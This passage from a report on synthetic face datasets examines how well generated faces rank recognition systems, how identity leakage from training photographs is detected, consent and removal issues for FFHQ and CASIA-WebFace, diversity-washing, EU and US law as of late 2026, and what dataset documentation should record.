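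The two recognition sets can contradict each other. Ramesh and colleagues ran an ArcFace model on the faces Liang and colleagues generated and found that smiling caused the most failures for Black women, at 50%. On the faces Ramesh's team generated, Black women had much lower error rates for smiling than other groups. Ramesh's team suspects uncontrolled side effects in Liang's older set, and found that its released files do not match the published description. But the pairs in the two sets differ in so many ways that a tester cannot tell which result is right without photographs.

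### Ranking systems with Syn-Multi-PIE

Many testers have a simpler need, which is to find out which of several systems is best. For this, a generated set doesn't have to reproduce the error rates on photographs, as long as it puts the systems in the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement: it is 1 if two tests order the systems identically, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n systems,

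ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's positions in the two orders.

Colbois and colleagues compared Syn-Multi-PIE with Multi-PIE, the studio collection it imitates, using 64 identities from each and six recognition systems. The table gives the percentage of mated pairs that each system rejected at a threshold that accepted one non-mated pair in 1,000. "Real" is Multi-PIE and "gen." is Syn-Multi-PIE. The last row is calculated from the figures above it.

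| System | Lighting, real | Lighting, gen. | Expression, real | Expression, gen. | Pose, real | Pose, gen. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor graph | 42 | 43 | 46 | 46 | 66 | 67 |
| LGBPHS | 43 | 30 | 42 | 38 | 72 | 67 |
| ArcFace | 11 | 12 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 51 |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 45 | 26 | 44 |
| ArcFace, retrained | 8 | 10 | 16 | 44 | 40 | 47 |
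| Rank correlation | | 0.89 | | −0.37 | | 0.97 |

Twelve of the 18 error rates on the synthetic set are within five percentage points of those on the real set, and Colbois and colleagues conclude that the synthetic set can stand in for the real one. The ranking of the systems supports this conclusion for lighting and pose, but for expression the ranking is closer to reversed. The three networks that handled real expressions best had error rates about three times as high on the generated ones, while the error rates of the older hand-designed methods (the first two rows) hardly changed.

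They blame this mainly on generated people who look too much alike. When many non-mated pairs score highly, the threshold has to rise to keep false matches at one in 1,000, and more mated pairs then fall below it. Even where the ranking held, the generated faces separated the networks poorly. The best and worst of the four networks were 29 points apart on real changes of pose, but 7 points apart on generated ones.

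### Twelve synthetic sets against seven real ones

In July 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They tested 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic sets and seven real benchmarks, and ranked the models by four error measures: the equal error rate, and the share of mated pairs rejected when one non-mated pair in 100, one in 1,000 or none is accepted. The table gives the average rank correlation with the real benchmarks for eight of the synthetic sets.

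| Synthetic set | Made for | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | training | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | training | 0.87 |
| DCFace | training | 0.77 |
| SynFace | training | 0.61 |
| SFace2 | training | 0.48 |
| Langevin-DisCo | training | 0.40 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | testing | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | testing | −0.52 |

The two sets made for testing did worst. *SIG* (2024) presents ControlFace10k as an evaluation set balanced by race, gender, age and pose, but this balance did not make up for its lookalike identities. A tester who chose a system by its ControlFace10k score would tend to choose one of the worse systems.

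MorphFace and Vec2Face produce rankings that match those from real benchmarks about as well as the real benchmarks' rankings match one another. On the strictest measure, which allows no false matches, the real benchmarks' average correlations with each other range from 0.58 to 0.78, and MorphFace reaches 0.79. The error rates from the generated sets are less dependable than their rankings. MorphFace's accuracy figures differ from the real ones by 3 points on average, but its error rates on the strictest measure differ by 24 points.

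Two of the 24 models were trained on images made with Vec2Face, and a model may do unusually well on faces from the generator that produced its training images. That could have distorted Vec2Face's ranking slightly, in either direction. Anyone repeating the test should leave such models out.

### Why the two studies disagree about Syn-Multi-PIE

The 2021 comparison was an easier test than the 2026 study. Two of its six systems predate neural networks and made several times as many errors on lighting as the others, so they would come last on almost any set of faces. It also compared the results with those on Multi-PIE, the photographs that Syn-Multi-PIE copies down to the strength of each edit, and always paired a neutral, frontal reference with an image in which one thing had changed. The 2026 study drew its mated pairs at random, so a face turned left could be paired with a smiling one,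 and it compared the results with those on seven collections unrelated to Multi-PIE. The 2021 result for expression was an early sign of the problem.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also examined the similarity scores of mated and non-mated pairs. On real benchmarks, the two sets of scores overlap more for a weak model than for a strong one. On Syn-Multi-PIE, the overlap was almost the same for every model they plotted. They conclude that some of the dataset's pairs are too different for any reasonable model to match, while others are too easy.

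Such a set can favour the weaker of two models. Suppose that it has 3,000 pairs labelled as mated, of which 2,400 are easy, 200 are hard, and 400 are mislabelled because the edit produced a different person. Both models match all the easy pairs. The better model also matches 180 of the hard pairs and rejects all the mislabelled ones, for a score of 2,580. The weaker model matches only 160 of the hard pairs, but because it is worse at telling people apart, it also accepts 30 of the mislabelled ones and scores 2,590.

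### Checking a benchmark before trusting it

Testers should compare a synthetic benchmark with real ones before relying on it. They can run a varied group of models on the synthetic set and several sets of photographs, then calculate the rank correlation between the models' results for each pair of sets. The correlations between the real sets show how much agreement is possible. For accuracy, Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest a rank correlation above 0.9, with the lower end of its 95% interval above 0.75, and the same thresholds for linear correlation. They note that the right values depend on which models are compared. Six models are too few, because moving one by a few places in the ranking changes the correlation a great deal.

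Linear correlation alone is not enough to validate a synthetic test set. Syn-Multi-PIE has an average linear correlation of 0.64 but an average rank correlation of 0.03, probably because a few very weak models do badly on every test and raise the linear figure. The rankings should also agree at the threshold the system will use.

This check still requires photographs of real faces, but one laboratory with lawful access to them can validate a synthetic set that many others then use.

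Good agreement on overall rankings does not show that a synthetic set can measure bias. The 2026 study did not compare error gaps between demographic groups, and a synthetic set could rank 24 models correctly while making one group's faces too easy or too hard for all of them. Anyone using MorphFace or Vec2Face to measure bias should measure each model's gap on both the generated faces and photographs labelled by group, such as RFW, and check that the same groups have the highest error rates.

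## Privacy, consent and documentation

Generated faces can raise privacy and consent questions because the models that produce them are trained on photographs of real people, though some builders assume otherwise because nobody in the generated pictures exists. On the privacy page for its pretrained StyleGAN2 models, NVIDIA lists "None" for personally identifiable information that someone could generate or recover from them, and "Not Applicable" for consent. Researchers can test the first answer by looking for generated faces that resemble people in the training photographs, while the second depends on whether those people agreed to be included.

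### Looking for real people in a generated set

Identity leakage occurs when a generated face closely resembles someone in the training photographs. Webster, Rabin and colleagues showed in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) that GANs can produce such faces without copying any particular photograph. They also found that a person who appears unusually often in a training set can be at risk even when the set as a whole is diverse. This may matter for FFHQ, which has nearly five faces per Flickr account and could include several pictures of the same relative or friend.

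Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, searched finished datasets for leaked people as follows:

1. Run a recognition model on every generated face and every photograph that the generator learned from, to get an embedding for each.
2. Compare each generated face with each photograph by cosine similarity.
3. Sort the pairs by similarity and keep the closest. They kept 1,500 per dataset.
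4. Look at those pairs side by side. They published as leaks only pairs that several observers unanimously judged to show the same person.

The search is simple but large. A set the size of SFace, compared with CASIA-WebFace, needs about 314 billion comparisons.

Researchers checked six synthetic datasets and found faces leaked from the training photographs in all of them. SFace and IDnet come from StyleGAN2-ADA, and GANDiffFace gets its invented people from StyleGAN3. The other three, DCFace and two versions of IDiff-Face, come from diffusion models. Some leaked faces were slightly altered versions of a training photograph, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light. DCFace's makers had already removed images that were too similar to the training photographs, but leaks were still easy to find among the 100 most similar pairs of DCFace images and training photographs.

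The study shows that leakage occurs but gives no rate for it. Many of the closest pairs were false alarms, including images with no face and pairs that did not convince the observers. The researchers also set aside pairs of children, because both recognition models and people are poor at telling children apart. These pairs were most common with generators trained on FFHQ, which contains many young children. The check is therefore weakest for children, who are also least able to consent.

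The researchers also found that the recognition model matched almost every one of these closest pairs at a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. At that rate, comparing a generated face with the 494,414 photographs in CASIA-WebFace would produce about 49 matches by chance. A threshold suited to comparing two pictures is far too lenient for searching half a million, so they relied on human judgement.

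*Vec2Face* (2024) counts two identities as the same person only if their similarity exceeds 0.7, a stricter threshold that can miss leaks. At this threshold, 24.21% of CemiFace overlapped with WebFace4M, a collection of about four million celebrity photographs, while DCFace and Vec2Face's own dataset had no overlap. The DCFace result does not contradict the leaks found in 2024, because those came from a comparison with CASIA-WebFace. The paper also concludes that DCFace complies with regulations, but an automatic check against one collection cannot establish that.

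### Telling leakage from ordinary resemblance

Strangers can look alike, so a check for leakage needs to separate it from ordinary resemblance. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, tested nine generated datasets with five recognition models. They first repeated the usual method, which finds the closest photograph to each generated face and counts the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The results depended heavily on the recognition model. Against CelebA, one model flagged at most 1.6% of the images in any dataset, while another flagged at least 97.4% in every dataset.

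The method also flagged datasets whose makers had never used the photographs in question, which the researchers call "Phantom Leakage". Even with the five models averaged, all nine datasets scored 100% against both CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, although the makers of Syn-Multi-PIE, for example, had used neither. The percentages may still be useful for comparing datasets. Against FFHQ, the average of the five models flagged 63% to 77% of the images in three sets made with FFHQ-trained generators, but only 23% to 25% in three sets that did not use FFHQ.

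Their replacement, Scaled Overlap, uses the resemblance between real people as a baseline. For each photograph, they find the most similar photograph of somebody else. For each generated face, they find the most similar photograph. The score is

SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

where f_S(x) describes how often a generated face's closest match has similarity x, and F_R(x) is the share of photographs whose closest match scores below x. Suppose four photographs have closest matches of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A generated face whose closest match scores 0.55 beats three of the four, so it contributes 75, and the score is the average over all generated faces. A score of 50 means that generated faces are as close to real people as real people are to their nearest lookalikes. Anything higher is evidence of leakage.

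The researchers calculated the score for single images and again for identities, after averaging the embeddings of each person's images. The table gives some of the results.

| Generated set | Compared with | Role of those photographs | Score, images | Score, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | supplied the identities | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | trained the generator, supplied identity labels | 29.7 | 68.5 |
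| IDnet | CASIA-WebFace | trained the generator, supplied identity labels | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | none | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | trained the generator, supplied identities | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| SynFace | FFHQ | trained the generator | 18.9 | 33.3 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | FFHQ | trained the generator | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Three sets score above 50 on identities. The evidence is weakest for IDnet, whose score is less than ten points above IDiff-Face's on a collection that IDiff-Face's makers never used. SFace2 and IDnet both use real people as classes, though both had generally been treated as sets of invented people. Their single images score well below 50, so most are not suspiciously close to any photograph. Averaging the images of one invented person removes differences in pose and lighting, and the average is often closer to a real person than that person's nearest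 lookalike is.

In CemiFace, five of the 55 images in each identity are copies of a real photograph, so one image in eleven shows a real person. Removing them lowered the identity score only to 89. CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but its identities came from WebFace4M, which was also the source of the strongest leakage. A builder who checks only the generator's training photographs could therefore miss leakage from the real faces used to specify each new person.

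Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten photographs closest to each generated image. These usually came from six to eight different people, which suggests that a typical image draws on several people rather than copying one. In most sets, a single person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of images. The share was 5.6% for IDnet and 6.6% for SFace2 when compared with CASIA-WebFace. For SFace2, that is roughly 69,000 of about 1.05 million images.

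A low score does not rule out leakage of particular people. The score is an average, and the researchers showed that it rises in proportion to the share of real photographs mixed into a set. Suppose a clean set scores 5 and every leaked image scores the maximum of 100. If one image in ten were a leak, the set would score 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, far below 50. The researchers describe the score as a measure of whole datasets and recommend inspecting the closest pairs to find individual cases.

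The released FFHQ model looks safest in the table, but FFHQ has no identity labels, so the baseline counts two photographs of the same person as two people who look alike. This raises the baseline and lowers the score for any set made with the model. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which Tinsley and colleagues compared 69,372 StyleGAN2 faces with 57,094 photographs. The study found limited leakage from FFHQ and disagreement among five recognition models. The evidence supports calling leakage from this model uncommon, but it does not support NVIDIA's "None".

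Traces of the photographs can also survive in a recognition model trained on the generated faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) examined 11 such models and identified the generated dataset used to train each one. They also identified the real dataset used to train its generator for six of the 11 models (54.5%), whereas guessing among the seven real datasets would be right about one time in seven. The method identifies datasets, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular person's picture was included, but it could help an auditor test a developer's claims about where its data came from.

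### Where the photographs came from

Consent is a separate issue from leakage, and the two main collections behind StyleGAN2 datasets differ considerably in how their makers gathered the photos.

| | FFHQ | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70,000 faces | 494,414 images of 10,575 people |
| Source | Flickr | IMDb, a film and television database |
| Permission | licences chosen by the photographers | none |
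| Identity labels | no | yes |
| Sets made from it | Syn-Multi-PIE, SynFace | SFace, SFace2, IDnet |

NVIDIA built FFHQ only from pictures whose licences allow free non-commercial use, though some of these licences require crediting the photographer. In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that ethical and legal claims against FFHQ are therefore much weaker than those against CASIA-WebFace. The comparison is fair on copyright, but the people pictured did not necessarily choose the licences.

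To have a picture removed from FFHQ, a person must first hide it, delete it, change its licence or give it a special tag on Flickr, and then email NVIDIA with their Flickr username. Someone who appears in another person's photograph cannot do this, because they don't control the picture or the account that posted it. Deleting a picture from Flickr does not by itself remove it from the dataset. In *FFHQ Dataset*, Harvey found that 7,734 of the 67,646 source photographs, about 11%, had disappeared from Flickr or become private by August 2023, up from 3,262 in 2019. All 7,734 were still in the dataset.

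Removal also does not affect the copies that other people have downloaded or the StyleGAN2 models trained before the request. Harvey points out that removing even one image's influence from a model would require retraining it.

NVIDIA's privacy page describes personal information as "not collected by NVIDIA". This is hard to reconcile with the dataset's history, since the company's own researchers gathered the photographs and the accompanying file lists the photographs' authors, some by their real names.

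### Diversity-washing and lost consent

Whitney and Norman (2024) argue in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that generated data can make both diversity and consent look better than they are. Their two main cases concern faces rendered from 3D models, not faces made with StyleGAN2. Designers choose the features of these rendered faces much as players do when they create a video game character.

Norman had built synthetic test sets to evaluate face recognition, partly because the police and courts that rely on such systems are poorly placed to judge vendors' accuracy claims. One set came from Synthesis AI's commercial software. When the researchers set it to choose race at random, it produced mostly white people. The set had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but the software had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women, and it gave no warning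 about the imbalance.

Their other case is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 faces rendered from scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans are of Black men, and several other groups, including Black women and Arab men, have even fewer. If the software used every scan equally often, about 5,900 of the faces would derive from those 30 men, with different hair, clothes and expressions. Whitney and Norman call this statistical diversity without representational diversity. The variety within each group is limited to a few people and to the designers' ideas of what hair or clothing suits them, even where the number of faces looks adequate.

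"Real Risks of Fake Data" uses the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that makes a dataset appear to answer valid criticism while leaving the underlying problem in place. The paper describes making a harmful system look legitimate as the greater danger. A police force could buy a face recognition product that performed well on a "balanced" test set that contained little real information about the people most likely to suffer from a false match. The argument also applies to rebalanced StyleGAN2 sets, since equalizing group counts adds no variety to the groups that are rare in FFHQ.

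Whitney and Norman point out that much of privacy law gives people control by requiring companies to notify them and get their permission, and that regulators act when a company uses data without doing so. Generated data puts extra steps between the person and the product, as a face passes from a photograph into a generator, then a dataset, and finally a recognition model. By then the person has no way of knowing that their picture was used, so nobody complains, and a regulator would struggle to trace the data. Whitney and Norman conclude that power shifts towards whoever designs the dataset, because the people it represents no longer have any say in it.

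### The case for generated faces

The main argument for generated face data is that it lets builders reduce harms that are unavoidable with scraped photographs. In the 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues list seven requirements for a good generated set, including low leakage, ethical sourcing and reduced bias. They argue that builders can meet these by adjusting the generator, whereas the maker of a scraped set can do little about who is in it. Sharing a generated set also exposes fewer people, and even a leaked face usually comes without a name, while CASIA-WebFace groups its photographs by person.

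The strongest example of ethical sourcing is DigiFace-1M, which uses scans of 511 people who consented. These appear to be the same scans that Whitney and Norman criticise. Consent does not solve the problem of representation, because a dataset built from volunteers will have few examples of any group with few volunteers.

Critics and defenders of generated face datasets disagree less than they seem to. Whitney and Norman say that Norman's evaluation needed generated faces, and they support generated data that comes from properly consented pictures, especially if the communities it represents help to create it. They disagree with the defenders mainly about generated sets built on photographs taken without permission. Defenders regard these sets as a clear improvement on sharing the photographs. The leakage evidence partly supports this view, since most generated images resemble several people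 rather than one. But the people photographed still have not consented, and dataset builders should not present a lower risk of exposure as consent.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

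The ban probably does not cover scraping photographs to train a face generator. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that harvest facial images to build models that generate fictitious people. But the guidelines give collecting millions of social media photographs to train face recognition as an example of banned conduct. A company that scrapes photographs, trains a generator on them and then uses the generated faces to train face recognition falls between these two examples. The guidelines are not binding, so such a company would be taking a legal risk.

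The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to scraping that the ban does not cover. It protects information about any identifiable living person, and its rules on consent concern the person in the picture, whatever licence the photographer chose. A company may rely on a lawful basis other than consent, but it must be able to justify doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission also says in its guidelines that posting a picture on social media is not consent to its inclusion in a face recognition database. A generated face is generally outside the GDPR if it resembles nobody in particular, but may fall within it if people could recognise it as a real person.

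The AI Act also sets data rules for high-risk systems, including those that identify people remotely, infer emotions from faces or sort people by protected attributes such as race. Article 10 requires providers to document where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was originally collected. They must also examine the data for bias, identify gaps and make sure it is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act does not exempt generated data. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

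The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), affects testing for bias. Photographs labelled by race are sensitive data, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, under the same safeguards, to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that make or use other AI systems. One condition is that generated or anonymised data would not be adequate. Nobody has shown that generated test sets reliably measure gaps between groups, so a company may be able to justify testing on photographs, but it would have to make that case.

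The United States has no comparable federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Whitney and Norman explain that when a company has collected data deceptively, the agency's settlements have required it to delete both the data and the models trained on it. Losing a model can hurt a company far more than a fine. Whitney and Norman list cases involving the photo storage app Everalbum, the weight-loss app Kurbo, Amazon's Ring cameras and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

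The companies settled, so courts have not defined how far the FTC's power to order deletion extends. It is unclear whether an order would cover faces generated by a banned model, or a recognition system trained on those faces. Whitney and Norman discuss Rite Aid, whose face recognition system was trained on store camera footage used without consent and wrongly flagged customers from certain protected groups as likely criminals. They argue that if Rite Aid had trained the system on generated faces, the FTC could not have relied on the missing consent and would have had to prove that the system was unfair in use.

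Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data. People have sued under that law over IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, which IBM built from publicly available photographs.

### What the documentation has to record

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires technical documentation that covers the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how the provider labelled and cleaned it. Developers of such systems will need this information from whoever supplied their generated faces. For a StyleGAN2 set, useful documentation covers the following:

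- **The generator.** This means the exact version of the model, the photographs it learned from, and the licence. NVIDIA restricts its pretrained StyleGAN2 models to non-commercial use, so a commercial user needs to know whether the faces came from one of them.
- **Consent.** The builder should state separately what the photographers agreed to and what the people in the pictures agreed to, and whether the photographs include children. "Permissively licensed" answers only the question about photographers.
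- **Other real data.** Recognition models and attribute classifiers also learned from photographs. CemiFace shows that the photographs used to define identities can leak more than those used to train the generator.
- **Sampling and filtering.** The truncation value, the latent codes and any filters belong here, along with how many faces each filter removed from each group.
- **Labels.** For each label, the documentation should say whether it came from a person, a classifier or an edit, and give error rates by group.
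- **People behind each group.** A table of generated faces by race and gender should also give the number of photographs or scans behind each count. Without the 511 scans, the 100,000 faces in FaceSynthetics would look far more varied than they are.
- **The leakage check.** A bare statement that the builder found no leakage is almost meaningless, given how much the result depends on the recognition model. The builder should name the models and thresholds, include a comparison with photographs that the generator never used, and say how many of the closest pairs people inspected and how they handled children.
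- **Removal requests.** The documentation should name a contact and record which version of the photographs the generator learned from. If someone asks to be removed, the builder can compare that person's photographs with the dataset and delete the faces that resemble them. Removing their influence from the generator would require retraining it without their photographs, and the builder should state in advance whether they would do that.
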